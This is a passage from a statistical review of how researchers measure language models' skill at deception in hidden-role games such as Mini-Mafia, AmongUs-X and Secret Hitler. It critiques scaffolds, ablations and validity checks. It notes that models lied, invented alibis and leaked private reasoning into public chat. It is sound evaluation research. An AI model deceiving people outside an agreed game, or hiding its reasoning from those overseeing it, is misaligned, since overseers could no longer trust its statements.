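The prediction is 0.323 − 0.575 + 0.532 = 0.280, which means the mafia has a 57% chance of winning. The mafia actually won 51 of 100 games. The same calculation can be done for 20 line-ups in the published results, and its predictions miss by 8 percentage points on average. Most of that is sampling error, since each prediction uses three win rates from only 100 games each. The full fit uses all the line-ups and should be more precise.

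#### How well the formula predicts

Costa and Vicente tested the formula by cross-validation. They divided the 140 line-ups into five groups and predicted the win rates in each group using parameters fitted to the other four. The average squared error, which they call a Brier score, was 0.0073, which is 76.6% lower than their baseline's 0.0312.

The paper describes its baseline as always predicting 50%, but that would score about 0.052 on the published win counts. The figure of 0.0312 matches always predicting the overall average of 35%, which is harder to beat, so the result is better than the paper suggests.

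An average squared error of 0.0073 corresponds to a typical miss of 8.5 percentage points. Even someone who knew the true chances would miss by about 4.5 points, because 100 games don't give an exact win rate. The formula and its estimated parameters therefore add an error of about 7 points.

The test also does not cover most combinations, including all 720 with a different model in each role. The errors were largest where the formula predicted a high chance of a mafia win. Costa and Vicente expected this, because the second-order approximation is least accurate when the gap between m and d is large.

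The formula also can't represent a villager who judges some models well and others badly. As villagers, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 3 Mini each won 82 games against the GPT-4.1 Mini background. Against GPT-5 Mini, Claude won 93 and Grok won 98, but against Mistral 7B, Claude won only 43 while Grok won 70. Under the formula, two villagers with positive sensitivity must both win more than half their games against a given background or both win less than half. Claude's true win rate against Mistral 7B could be 50%, with the 43 due to chance, but the formula would then require Claude's sensitivity to be zero, which its 93 wins against GPT-5 Mini rule out.

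#### What the games show about the models

Every model faced the same five backgrounds, so the models' average win rates are also directly comparable. Each figure below comes from 500 games and has a standard error of about two percentage points, so a gap of less than six points between two models is not clear evidence of a difference.

| Model | Wins as mafioso | Wins as villager | Wins as detective |
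|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 40% | 71% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 37% | 72% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | 54% | 71% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 35% | 84% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 33% | 63% | 63% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 28% | 58% | 74% |
| Mistral 7B | 27% | 56% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 25% | 59% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21% | 58% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 56% | 23% |

Grok 3 Mini is clearly the best villager. Costa and Vicente also single out Claude Sonnet 4 as the worst, but five other models are within five points of it. They rank GPT-5 Mini first as detective, although four models are within about three points. Their tables are inconsistent for the games in which GPT-5 Mini played every role. The town has 65 wins in one place and 72 in another. If 65 is correct, GPT-5 Mini would have one fewer detective win than Grok 3 Mini.

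The strongest models differ little as detectives because most of them make the obvious choice to reveal their finding early. GPT-5 Mini did so in the first round of discussion in 99.8% of games. Among low-scoring models, disclosure mostly measures whether a model reveals its finding at all.

Across the ten models, wins as mafioso and wins as villager correlate at +0.63. With so few models, this is only borderline significant, but it does not support the trade-off that Mirakhor inferred from self-play.

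Mini-Mafia also avoids dilution, since it has one mafioso and one undecided villager. The models' win rates have a standard deviation of 7 percentage points as mafioso and 9.5 as villager, but the two spreads are about equal without Grok 3 Mini. Deception doesn't vary more than detection here, although it seemed to at Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's mixed tables.

### How opponents affect what a test can show

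Some opponents reveal differences between deceivers much better than others. These are the mafioso's wins per 100 games against each background:

| Background | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 Mini | 1 | 20 | 9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 3 | 30 | 16 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 26 | 49 | 35 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 20 | 58 | 42 |
| Mistral 7B | 35 | 59 | 49 |

Skilled liars have little advantage over clumsy ones when villagers vote almost at random. Against Mistral 7B, for example, eight of the ten models won between 45 and 54 games. The standard error of a difference between two models is seven points, so the differences among these eight could be due to chance. Even the full range, from 35 to 59 wins, is not much wider than chance would produce among ten equally good models.

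Against Grok 3 Mini, the models fall into clearer groups. DeepSeek V3.1 and the two Claude models won 15 to 20 games, while Llama, Mistral and Qwen won one or two. But the mafia wins so rarely that most games have the same result whichever model plays the mafioso.

Under the formula, the information that one game provides about m is proportional to v² × p × (1 − p), so the best test combines a sensitive villager with a fairly even contest. Against the Grok 3 Mini background, p averages 0.09, so p × (1 − p) is about 0.08. If Grok 3 Mini remains the villager but Mistral 7B becomes the detective, a Grok 3 Mini mafioso wins 38% of games and the product rises to 0.24. An experimenter could get the same information from about a third as many games with this lineup.

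Costa and Vicente also ranked the models without the formula. They standardised the win rates within each background to give every background the same spread, then averaged the results. This gives the uninformative Mistral games as much weight as the others. The two rankings are similar, which Costa and Vicente call independent validation, but both use the same games.

Weak opponents aren't always easy to deceive. In He and colleagues' Insider games, groups played by Qwen3-1.7B asked such poor questions that the Insider often had to be the one to name the secret word. These groups caught the Insider in 76% of the games in which somebody found the word. Groups played by GPT-5 Mini worked the word out together, which helped the Insider blend in, and they caught the Insider in only 26% of such games.

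### Choosing a panel and the number of games

A fixed panel of opponents is usually best for supporting a claim about deceptive skill. Cross-play is better for comparing both roles, and mixed tables are better for studying how one model affects a varied group.

The panel should include several models from different developers. The experimenter can run a short pilot to find out which ones make useful opponents. If every deceiver wins almost always or almost never, the experimenter should adjust the line-up until typical win rates are between about 30% and 70%. If win rates are near 50% no matter which model plays the deceiver, the opponents may be voting at random, and a more attentive model would be a better choice.

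An experiment needs about 400 games per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two models near a 50% win rate. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 1,600 games per model. Costa and Vicente's 500 games per model and role are enough to detect differences of about nine points.

It is better to spread those games over more opponents than to play them all against one. Suppose a model's results vary by 7 percentage points from one opponent to another for reasons its general skill doesn't explain, similar to the error left by the Mini-Mafia formula. The standard error of its estimated performance against opponents in general is then:

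| Opponents | Games against each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 7.4 points |
| 5 | 80 | 4.0 points |
| 10 | 40 | 3.3 points |

More games against the same single opponent could never bring the error below 7 points.

The panel should stay the same when new models arrive, or their results can't be compared with those of older models. Downloadable models are safer for this than models that a company can change or withdraw. A player that makes random moves is another stable reference point. He and colleagues added one and found that the median model was 205 Elo points above it in hidden-role games. But nothing a deceiver says can change a random player's vote, so beating it shows that a model can play the game but isn't evidence that it can deceive.

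## Fixing prompts, memory aids and the discussion format

A score in a hidden-role game reflects both the model and its scaffold of prompts, memory aids and checks. Bauer ranked five models on Secret Hitler with two aids: the models wrote out their reasoning before each action and kept private notes. Playing as a Liberal, Llama 3.3 70B correctly named 36.2% of the other players' roles, slightly less than the 37.5% expected from guessing. In a separate test without the aids, it named 43.1%. As the Fascist, it won 33.3% of its games in the ranking and 55.2% without the aids. The higher rate would have moved it from fourth place to second if the other models' scores had stayed the same.

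### Prompt wording and length of discussion

The standard Mini-Mafia prompt explains the rules, lists how many players hold each role, and describes the mafia as trying to blend in, spread doubt and mislead the town. Costa and Vicente replaced its roughly 800 words with 12 that gave only the player's name, the other players' names and the fact that they were playing Mafia. They kept the player's memory log and the instruction for the current move. A third version used the same short prompt but extended the discussion from two rounds to eight.

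Deception scores under the standard prompt correlated at 0.5 ± 0.2 with scores under the short prompt and with scores from the eight-round version. The two short-prompt versions correlated at 0.6 ± 0.2 with each other. At a correlation of 0.5, about one in three pairs of models swaps order. The description of the rankings in the paper's text as dependent on the prompt is more accurate than the phrase "highly consistent" in a figure caption.

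Ten models are too few to show how much the models' rankings depend on the prompt. With ten models, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.9. Chance also lowers the correlation, because even a repeat of the same test would rank the models somewhat differently. Judging by the spread of the published win rates, two runs of 100 games per model under the standard prompt should correlate at about 0.87 if GPT-4.1 Mini plays the other roles, but only at about 0.4 if Mistral 7B does. A correlation of 0.5 between prompts would therefore suggest a real effect of the prompt with GPT-4.1 Mini in the other roles, but no effect with Mistral 7B.

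If the effect is real, it could have several causes. The short prompt omits that there is exactly one mafioso and that the game has a detective, so players depend more on what they learned about Mafia in training. The standard prompt also presents deception as a normal part of the game. Without that framing, a model that is reluctant to lie may deceive less as the mafioso, and its score would fall because of willingness, not skill. Finally, every seat received the short prompt, so a mafioso's score could change because the villager played differently. Changing the prompt for one seat at a time would separate these effects.

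Only the comparison between the two short-prompt versions isolates the effect of the number of rounds. A longer discussion gives players more time to make timing mistakes. In one published eight-round game, the detective, played by DeepSeek V3.1, at first only urges caution about Alice, the mafioso, and reveals its finding after she asks whether it is claiming a special role. The villager calls the claim "massive and convenient", and the town arrests the detective. In a two-round game, the detective has much less opportunity to wait.

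The temperature setting, which controls how varied a model's replies are, seems to matter less. Costa and Vicente used 0.7, and pilot runs at 0.5 and 0.9 produced no significant change.

### Speaking order and names

Across the 14,000 Mini-Mafia games, the mafia won 41.5% of games when the mafioso spoke last, 36.4% when the villager did, and 28.3% when the detective did. The mafia won 35.4% overall, so speaking last raised the mafioso's win rate by 6 points and the detective's by 7. These gains understate the effect because the overall rates include the games in which that player spoke last. The mafia's win rate was 13 points higher when the mafioso spoke last than when the detective did, a difference at least as large as the gap between most pairs of models in the mafioso's role.

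The direction of this effect may depend on the game. In Fu's Impostor Game, speaking late slightly hurt the impostor.

Players' names matter less. Averaged over all roles, players named Bob won 56.0% of their games and players named Diana won 53.8%, a gap of 2.2 points with a standard error of 0.7. The effect on mafiosos and detectives may be somewhat larger, since a third of these players were villagers, who make no contested claim that others must decide whether to trust. Costa and Vicente also mention a mild gender bias, but the gap between male and female names was 0.4 points, less than its standard error of about 0.5. They cite the game in which Alice votes out Diana as an example of name bias, but an average effect of two points can't explain a single vote.

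The usual remedy is to draw the names and speaking order at random for each game. In 100 games, the mafioso would then speak last about 33 times, give or take five. Speaking last in five extra games would raise the mafia's win rate by about half a percentage point, far less than the standard error of almost five points.

Balancing goes further by using every arrangement equally often. Mini-Mafia has 24 ways to assign four names to four roles and six speaking orders for the three survivors, so 144 games cover each combination once. Balancing adds little precision, but it takes no extra effort and prevents a small experiment from getting an uneven mix of arrangements by chance.

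A fixed order does more harm if it is tied to a role or a model. If the software always puts the tested model in the last seat, its score includes the advantage of that seat. Du and Zhang's Sheriff always spoke last, so some of the influence they measured may come from speaking last.

### Written reasoning and private notes

Bauer tested several aids on Llama 3.3 70B in five-player Secret Hitler, with more than 100 games for each version. The first row gives the win rates without aids, and the other rows give the changes in percentage points.

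| Aid | Liberal | Fascist | Hitler |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 55.2% | 87.6% |
| Written reasoning before each action (chain-of-thought) | −7.8 | −23.3 | −8.7 |
| Private notes from earlier rounds | −2.3 | +1.2 | +3.4 |
| Reasoning and notes | +3.9 | −19.6 | −5.7 |
| Prompt tailored to the role | −4.2 | −1.0 | −11.6 |
| Excerpts from a strategy guide | +2.6 | −20.6 | −0.9 |
| All of these | −6.4 | −10.8 | −7.2 |

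The largest drop was in the Fascist's win rate, which fell from 55.2% to 31.9%. The abstract gives this drop as 23.2%, but that figure is in percentage points, and the relative drop is 42%.

The size of the drop is uncertain, because only one player in five is the Fascist, so 100 games give only about 20 results in that role. The version without aids must have played more than 100 games, because a win rate of 87.6% as Hitler requires at least 89 games in that role. It probably had about 90 games as Fascist too. If the version with written reasoning had between 20 and 90 games as Fascist, the drop is two to three standard errors. The drop is also the largest of 18 changes in the table, so it probably overstates the true effect. Still, the Fascist's win rate fell in all three versions with written reasoning.

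These results also call for caution because nominally identical set-ups gave different win rates. With reasoning and notes, Llama won 50.7% of its games as a Liberal in this test but 41.3% in the ranking of the five models.

The drop is also poor evidence about lying. The four opponents were simple programs that chose their moves from reputation scores, which they updated based on other players' actions. A language model wrote their chat messages, but what Llama said could hardly affect their decisions. Llama also reasoned before its actions but not before its messages. The test therefore shows that written reasoning changed how Llama voted, nominated and played policies, but it doesn't show how reasoning would affect Llama's lies in chat.

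A separate test by Bauer did depend on talk. After each round, Llama 3.3 70B read the game so far and guessed the tested model's role, and a wrong or "unknown" guess counted in the deceiver's favour. Models built for reasoning did worse on this measure than some simpler ones, partly because their private reasoning sometimes appeared in the public chat, for instance when a reply reached its length limit before the reasoning ended. A higher limit, or a check that deletes unfinished reasoning, could raise such a model's deception score without any change to the model.

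Mirakhor ran three models with and without their built-in reasoning mode in AmongUs-X self-play. Reasoning improved detection skill slightly in all three, for example from 0.818 to 0.851 for Claude Haiku 4.5. It also made suspicion of the impostor rise more during meetings. Since the listeners were reasoning too, better listening could explain both changes.

### The AmongUs-X scaffold

AmongUs-X has the most elaborate scaffold of the experiments described here. Mirakhor added it because models playing earlier Among Us software invented their whereabouts, repeated hearsay as if they had seen it, confessed to kills and copied each other's accusations. It works as follows:

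1. After each turn, every player fills in a ledger of at most 80 words with fixed slots for the current room, past movements, suspicions, tasks and witnessed crimes. An impostor's ledger replaces the witnessed crimes with a plan that names an alibi, a player to frame and a player to kill.
2. The prompt keeps what the player saw separate from what others said. Players may claim to have been in a room, or to have seen someone there, only if the first record supports it.
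3. When an impostor kills, the software chooses an alibi: a room that is not adjacent and contains one of the impostor's fake tasks. Before the meeting, it also offers a menu of three lies. The impostor can use a safe alibi, frame a particular crewmate, or claim that the victim was alive somewhere else shortly before the kill.
4. A validator scores each message by matching text patterns. It deducts 100 points for claims about rooms the speaker never visited, and 50 for an impostor's confession or for mentioning the game software. A message with a negative total goes back for rewriting, up to twice.
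5. The meeting has three stages, for testimony, cross-examination and final arguments. Each speaker receives a part, such as prosecutor or defender, that fits the evidence it holds.
6. Flags in the listeners' prompts mark claims about locations as detected lies or as confirmed, if the software can check them.

Taken literally, the validator's rule about unvisited rooms would reject the alibi that the software supplies. The software presumably exempts that alibi, in which case impostors can lie about where they were only by using it.

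#### What the ablations found

An ablation tested the validator by removing it to see what it contributed. With the validator on, the share of crewmates' messages that contained invented claims fell from 26.3% to 7.8%, and the share that parroted other players fell from 24.9% to 8.4%. The share of impostors' messages with a deceptive alibi rose from 17.8% to 54.6%.

The validator sent back only about 6–9% of messages in cross-play, but the share of messages with a deceptive alibi changed by 37 percentage points, so the validator's rewriting can't account for the whole change. Either the comparison also switched off other aids, such as the ready-made alibis, or players spoke differently for some reason besides the rewriting. The figures are therefore better evidence for the effect of the scaffold as a whole than for the effect of the validator.

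The memory ablation is more informative. The rate of invented claims was 59.8% without memory, 64.5% with free-form notes and 7.8% with the ledger. Notes alone did not help, so the benefit came from the fixed slots and the software's record. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's games relied on free-form notes, so counting every false statement in such games as a lie is especially risky.

These results describe only how players talked. A rise in deceptive alibis shows that impostors used the alibis they received, not that anyone believed them.

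#### Whether the aids reveal deceptive skill or replace it

Mirakhor calls the aids "benchmark controls rather than agent improvements", since they involve no training and are meant to reveal no hidden roles. The argument is that blunders can hide an ability. Suppose model A confesses or contradicts itself in 70% of meetings, but listeners believe it in 80% of the others. Model B blunders in 10% of meetings and convinces listeners in 50% of the others. Without aids, A succeeds in 24% of meetings and B in 45%. If the aids prevented every blunder and changed nothing else, A would succeed in 80% and B in 50%. The unaided ranking puts B first, even though A is more convincing when it doesn't blunder.

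The AmongUs-X aids prevent blunders, but the software also selects the false location and the player to frame, leaving the model to choose among the options and defend its choice. If a ready-made lie works in 60% of meetings whichever model tells it, models A and B both score 60%, and the test no longer measures either model's ability to devise a lie. One of Mirakhor's measures, alibi grounding, compares the rooms a player claims to have visited with the rooms it actually visited. For impostors, this partly measures the software's choice of alibi.

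Avoiding a confession is also arguably part of deceiving well. A model that forgets what it must conceal would be a poor deceiver outside the game, and a validator that deletes its confessions hides this weakness.

The scaffold also helps the listeners. In the second stage of the debate, players have to compare testimonies and look for contradictions, and the flags do part of this for them. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 25% chance that a player is an impostor, and the software flags half of all impostors but only 8% of crewmates, whose false claims are honest mistakes. By Bayes' rule, a flag raises the chance to 0.125 / (0.125 + 0.06), or 68%, before the listener has judged anything the player said.

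How serious this is depends on what information the software uses. If it uses only what the listener has seen, a flag reminds them of evidence they already had. If it uses the complete movement log, a flag reveals facts that no player could know and can expose a lie that would otherwise have worked. Mirakhor refers to "verified presence logs", which fits the second reading better.

The aids could therefore make deception look easier or harder than it is, and the two effects may not cancel out. Running the same meetings with the flags on and off would measure one of these effects directly.

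### Testing a ranking under two scaffolds

An experimenter who wants to rank models by deceptive skill should use at least two scaffolds:

1. Write both before seeing any results. The bare one contains the rules, the player's role, the game log and the reply format. The assisted one adds memory aids and checks against blunders. Try them out on models that won't be in the ranking, since a scaffold tuned to one model may favour it.
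2. Vary the deceivers' and the listeners' scaffolds separately. This gives four combinations, which show whether a change in the score comes from better lies or from better listening.
3. Run at least one combination twice. The correlation between the two runs, called the reliability, shows how much the ranking changes by chance.
4. Rank the models under each combination, and report broken formats, rewritten messages and leaked reasoning alongside the scores.

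The experimenter can allow for chance by dividing the correlation between two scaffolds' model rankings by the square root of the product of the rankings' reliabilities. If the rankings correlate at 0.5 and both reliabilities are 0.87, the corrected value is 0.57, so the scaffolds favour different models. If both reliabilities are 0.55, the corrected value is 0.91, and most of the disagreement is noise. With only ten models, the corrected value is very uncertain.

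Detecting a 10-point change in the gap between two particular models from one scaffold to another takes about 800 games per model under each scaffold. Detecting a 10-point gap under a single scaffold takes about 400 per model.

If every model improves by a similar amount and the order stays the same, the ranking doesn't depend on which of these two scaffolds is used, though the win rates still do. If the order changes by more than chance would explain, no single ranking holds for both scaffolds. Averaging the results would hide the disagreement, and the average would depend on which scaffolds the experimenter included.

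The pattern of disagreement can suggest a cause. If a model does well only with ready-made alibis, it is probably better at defending a lie than inventing one, and its games without them should contain confessions or unusable stories. If a model does worse with written reasoning, the experimenter should first check whether its private reasoning appears in its public messages. If the ranking of the models changes only when the listeners receive flags, the models probably differ in how often they tell lies that the software can check. A model that tells vague lies will then gain on one that tells specific lies, even though it has not become more convincing.

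## Testing whether a score reflects deceptive skill or general ability

A ranking can stay stable across several scaffolds and still mostly reflect how well the models remember and plan. A deception score therefore has to pass three checks. Repeating the experiment should give similar scores (reliability). The score should correlate with other measures of deception (convergent validity). It should correlate less with measures of memory, planning or honest play (discriminant validity).

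### The checks on an invented example

Suppose an experimenter tests 40 models in four ways and gets the correlations below. The replay effect is how much less the listeners suspect the model than they suspect a reference impostor after replays of the same meetings. The bold diagonal shows each test's reliability.

| | Mafioso win rate | Replay effect | Memory test | Villager win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
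| Mafioso win rate | **0.85** | | | |
| Replay effect | 0.60 | **0.75** | | |
| Memory test | 0.35 | 0.20 | **0.90** | |
| Villager win rate | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.65 | **0.85** |

The experimenter doesn't have to run everything twice to estimate reliability. They can split the games at random into two halves, score every model in each half, and correlate the two sets of scores. Scores from half the games are noisier than scores from all of them, which the Spearman–Brown formula corrects:

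Reliability = 2r / (1 + r)

Here r is the correlation between the halves. If it is 0.74, the reliability of the full test is 0.85.

With these reliabilities, the mafioso win rate and the replay effect would correlate at only √(0.85 × 0.75) = 0.80 even if they measured the same skill. The observed correlation of 0.60 is about three quarters of that. It is also higher than the win rate's correlations with memory (0.35) and honest play (0.45), so the mafioso win rate passes all three checks.

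A deception score would fail if it correlated at 0.30 with the replay effect and 0.75 with the memory test. But some overlap with memory is normal, because a liar has to keep track of the story.

Convergent evidence also has to come from separate information. In He and colleagues' SOCIALGYM, a model judge read the transcripts and scored every player's social behavior. The models' average scores correlated at 0.98 with their Elo ratings, but the paper notes that the transcripts included the game results, so the judge knew who had won.

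### The correlations in AmongUs-X

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso use impostor wins to measure deception because they consider deception central to winning Among Us. They also scored individual steps for deception, but only in games between two models, and two models are too few to correlate those scores with impostor wins.

Mirakhor tested the assumption on the 20 models in AmongUs-X cross-play. The table shows how three kinds of role rating, all computed from wins, correlate with other measures.

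| Role rating | Crewmates: detection skill | Impostors: suspicion change | Impostors: kills and survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of the win rate | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Bradley–Terry | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| TrueSkill | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.49 |

Mirakhor's data are too weak to support two of the paper's conclusions: that successful impostors win by surviving, "without engaging in active deception", and that no rating based only on wins and losses can measure deception.

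#### How uncertain the correlations are

The usual interval for a correlation r across n models uses Fisher's transformation:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with a standard error of 1 / √(n − 3)

The correlation between impostor ratings and suspicion change is 0.22 across 20 models. Its Fisher z is also 0.22, with a standard error of 0.24. Going two standard errors each way and converting back gives an interval from about −0.25 to 0.60, so impostor ratings could be unrelated to suspicion change or quite closely related to it. For their correlation of 0.47 with kills and survival, the interval is 0.03 to 0.76.

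The two impostor correlations, 0.47 and 0.22, aren't statistically distinguishable either. The test of their difference depends partly on how suspicion change correlates with the index of kills and survival. If that correlation is similar in cross-play to the 0.54 found in self-play, the difference is only about 1.2 standard errors. Establishing a difference of this size would take around 110 models.

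Mirakhor's own intervals are narrower, at −0.10 to 0.42 and 0.25 to 0.61, because they come from resampling games and meetings while keeping the same 20 models. They show how much the correlations might vary if these models played again. A claim about ratings in general also has to account for variation from the choice of models.

The contrast between the roles is clearer, but only with the simplest rating. With that rating, the correlation is 0.81 for crewmates and 0.22 for impostors, a gap of about 2.6 standard errors if we treat the two correlations as independent. With Bradley–Terry and TrueSkill, the gap is one standard error or less. The three ratings use the same games, so they aren't three separate tests.

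Even the 0.81 correlation doesn't show that crewmate ratings measure detection in particular, because the ratings correlate just as highly (0.83) with how much the crewmates agree on whom to vote for, whether or not that player is an impostor.

#### Results that depend on the rating formula

Mirakhor also argues that if ratings tracked deception, impostors with higher ratings should have less truthful alibis. With the log-odds rating, the correlation between rating and untruthfulness was −0.18, which Mirakhor counts as further evidence against the ratings. With Bradley–Terry it was +0.51, which by the same argument would be evidence for them. (Neither figure says much about skill, since the scaffold supplied the false alibis.)

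Impostor ratings correlated at 0.50 with how much the impostors agreed on a target, but a few unusual models probably produced this result. When Mirakhor used the models' ranks instead of their values, which limits the influence of outliers, the correlation was exactly zero.

#### An index that contains part of winning

The index of kills and survival combines two shares:

Index = 2πσ / (π + σ)

where π is the number of kills divided by the number of crewmates, and σ is the share of the game that the impostor survived. Suppose a lone impostor faces four crewmates, kills three and wins. Then π is 0.75, σ is 1, and the index is 0.86.

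Suppose the crewmates eject the impostor after one kill. The ejection ends the game, so by Mirakhor's definition the impostor still survived the whole game, and σ is 1. With π at 0.25, the index is 0.40. In games with one impostor, σ is always 1, so the index measures only kills.

Killing crewmates is also how impostors come to outnumber them, so some correlation between the index and winning is built in. That correlation doesn't show that impostors win through survival instead of deception, because an impostor who misleads the crewmates at a meeting also survives to kill again.

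The crewmates' version of the index, which combines completed tasks with survival, shows how misleading such a correlation can be. It correlates at −0.44 with crewmate ratings. Doing tasks and staying alive surely don't make crewmates lose, so the correlation is probably negative because good crewmates eject the impostors early, when many tasks are still unfinished.

#### Whether wins can measure deception

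The low correlation of 0.22 has several possible explanations. Deception may rarely decide games of AmongUs-X, as Mirakhor believes. But suspicion change is also a flawed measure, since even a skilled liar scores badly against good listeners. The ready-made alibis may also have made the models' lies more similar.

Noise also lowers the correlation. The closed models averaged at most about 90 cross-play games each as impostor, compared with more than 500 for the open-weight models. If reliability were 0.6 for the impostor ratings and 0.5 for suspicion change, a true correlation of 0.40 would appear as 0.22. Mirakhor doesn't report either reliability.

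A weak result in one game does not extend to every rating based on wins. In Mini-Mafia, one vote decides the game, so there is much more reason to expect wins to reflect deception. Checking this would require suspicion reports from the villager.

Testing for a correlation across models takes about 30 models for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, and about 160 for one of 0.22. A more practical test is to check, within each model, whether its impostors win more often after meetings that lowered suspicion of them. This test can use thousands of meetings, but it still has to control for the evidence against the impostor, because a witness to a kill both raises suspicion and makes the impostor likely to lose.

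### A reliable ranking that follows general ability

The ranking of ten models by He and colleagues easily passes the reliability check. The split-half reliability was 0.94 for the six hidden-role games and 0.97 for all 18 competitive games (the other four of the 22 games reward cooperation or coordination). But these figures combine both sides of each game. The deceiving side's ratings alone would be less reliable, since they use only half the games.

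The hidden-role ranking does worse on discriminant validity. It correlated at 0.81 with MMLU-Pro and 0.76 with GPQA, two tests of general knowledge and reasoning. It correlated at 0.90 with ToMBench and 0.87 with FANToM, which test understanding of what characters in a story or conversation know and believe. With only ten models, these differences are too small to show that the games measure an understanding of other minds more than general ability. The 95% confidence interval for the MMLU-Pro correlation runs from about 0.37 to 0.95.

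Convergent validity is also doubtful. SOCIALGYM includes four bluffing games, Liar's Dice, Skull, Coup and Sheriff of Nottingham, in which players misrepresent their dice, cards or goods. He and colleagues tag these and all the hidden-role games as tests of deception. But the correlation between the bluffing and hidden-role rankings, calculated from their published ratings, is only 0.37, although both rankings are reliable enough to allow a correlation of about 0.92.

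The hidden-role ranking thus agrees more closely with a knowledge test than with another set of games about misleading people. The interval for 0.37 runs from about −0.3 to 0.8, so this is a warning sign rather than a firm result. Pooling the two sets under the label "Deception" hides the problem, because the pooled ranking orders 43 of the 45 pairs of models the same way as the overall ranking.

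The choice of models contributes to the high correlations with general tests. The ten models range from Qwen3-1.7B, which can run on a phone, to GPT-5 Mini, so almost any demanding test would rank them in a similar order. To show that a score measures more than general ability, an experimenter should include several models with similar benchmark results and check whether the score still separates them reliably.

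One measure in SOCIALGYM is more promising. In The Chameleon, the citizens know a secret word and must hint at it without revealing it to the Chameleon. The share of games in which a model's citizens kept the word out of their clues correlated at 0.85 with FANToM and 0.76 with PrivacyLens, a test of whether models recognise when sharing information is inappropriate. Correlations with the two general tests were lower, at 0.34 to 0.51 for this measure and a similar one from Spyfall.

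This measures how well honest players keep a secret, which is related to concealment but isn't deception. The pattern also depended on how He and colleagues scored a second privacy test, ConfAIde. The Chameleon measure had a correlation of −0.32 with ConfAIde under the original scoring and +0.37 after they changed which part of a reply counted as a leak. They had a sensible reason for the change, but an experimenter should make such choices before seeing the correlations.

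### Designs that isolate deception

#### The same model in honest and deceptive roles

Subtracting a model's rating in an honest role from its rating in a deceptive role should remove some of the effect of general competence. He and colleagues calculated this difference for each model in each hidden-role game. They also ran games with random moves to find out how much of the difference comes from the rules. In The Chameleon, for example, random play gives the deceiving side a 200-point Elo advantage.

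The subtraction works only if general competence helps equally in both roles. In Undercover, most players receive one secret word and two receive a related one, and nobody knows which group they are in. Majority-role ratings ranged from 815 to 1521, but minority-role ratings ranged only from 781 to 995. Strong models therefore get a large negative difference just because they play the majority role so well.

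GPT-5 Mini had the worst difference score, at −568 points, even though it was the only model that, as an undercover player, worked out the majority's word and began describing that instead of its own. Players who did this went out in the first vote 19% of the time, compared with 37% for those who kept describing their own word.

Models with a large difference in one game don't tend to have a large one in the others, as they should if the difference captured a general talent for deception. Across the 15 pairs of hidden-role games, the correlation between the published differences averages 0.04. Some of this is noise, since each model played each side of a game only 27 times, which gives a difference a standard error of at least 95 points. But in several games the models' differences vary by about 200 points, so noise probably isn't the whole explanation. A model that is relatively good at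 playing a werewolf isn't necessarily relatively good at playing a Chameleon, so a claim about deceptive skill needs evidence from more than one game.

#### Games with and without discussion

Removing the discussion from a game shows how much of a result depends on talk. *Hoodwinked* (O'Gara, 2023) did this with GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in one of the first experiments of this kind. In the game, players search a locked house for a key while one of them tries to kill the rest. After each murder, the survivors each make one statement and then vote on whom to banish.

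Discussion mostly helped the innocent players. When GPT-3 Curie played every role, they banished the killer in 55% of games with discussion and 33% without it. With GPT-3.5, the figures were 43% and 32%.

O'Gara then separated players who had seen the murder from those who hadn't. Witnesses have little to learn from discussion, so if they vote less accurately after it, they have probably been misled. Accuracy among Curie's witnesses fell from 82% without discussion to 70% with it. GPT-3.5's witnesses always voted for the killer.

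The comparison is clever, but the drop may be due to chance. In O'Gara's comparison of models, only about a fifth of murders had a witness. At that rate, 100 games would produce roughly 30 witness votes, and the 12-point drop would be about one standard error. Even without discussion, 18% of the witnesses' votes were wrong, so simple mistakes were common.

O'Gara also argued that more advanced models were better killers because they were more persuasive. In 18 of 24 comparisons against the same innocent players, the more advanced killer was less likely to be caught. But the 24 comparisons involve only four models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were caught less often than the two GPT-3 models, Curie and the smaller Ada, in all 16 comparisons between the two pairs. In the other eight, which compare Curie with Ada and GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, the more advanced killer did better only twice.

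O'Gara checked whether the killers' actions could explain the difference between models. More and less advanced models killed in front of a witness about equally often (20% and 21% of murders) and committed nearly the same number of murders per game. However, the more advanced models usually waited longer before the first murder and let more players escape. The votes therefore took place in different situations, and persuasion may not explain the whole difference.

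He and colleagues improved on this design by replaying the same deals of Werewolf with and without discussion. The werewolves won 56% of games with discussion and 73% without it. When players wrote private reasoning instead of discussing, the werewolves won 69%. The villagers therefore benefited mainly from hearing each other, and only a little from the extra reasoning.

The models ranked in almost the same order when nobody could speak, so the order alone is poor evidence of skill at lying. Ratings with and without discussion correlated at 0.91, although the range from best to worst was 725 points with discussion and 232 without. The wider range could reflect both honest players sharing information and werewolves misleading others. Replaying a meeting with only the deceiver's messages changed, as described earlier, isolates the deceiver's contribution.

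#### Scripted movement with free speech

In Among Us, an impostor can win through good routes and well-timed kills. An experimenter can remove this advantage by scripting where the impostor goes and whom it kills, so that the tested model controls only what the impostor says at meetings. Every model then has to explain the same suspicious movements.

Suppose model A wins 45% of its games as impostor when it controls all its actions and 30% when its movement is scripted. Model B wins 35% and 38% under the same two conditions. A's lead came from movement, and B is the better talker. Scripting speech and leaving movement free would measure movement skill directly.

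The script should include difficult situations, such as a kill with a possible witness, because a cautious script leaves the impostor with nothing to explain. The model also needs a full record of the scripted moves, since without one a false alibi may be a wrong guess about where it has been rather than a lie. The main drawback is that the script removes deception by action, such as faking a task in front of a crewmate, so the result measures only verbal deception.

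#### Statistical adjustment

When the games are already over, an analyst can adjust for general ability with a partial correlation. This estimates how closely two measures would agree among models with the same general ability:

Partial correlation = (r₁₂ − r₁g × r₂g) / √((1 − r₁g²) × (1 − r₂g²))

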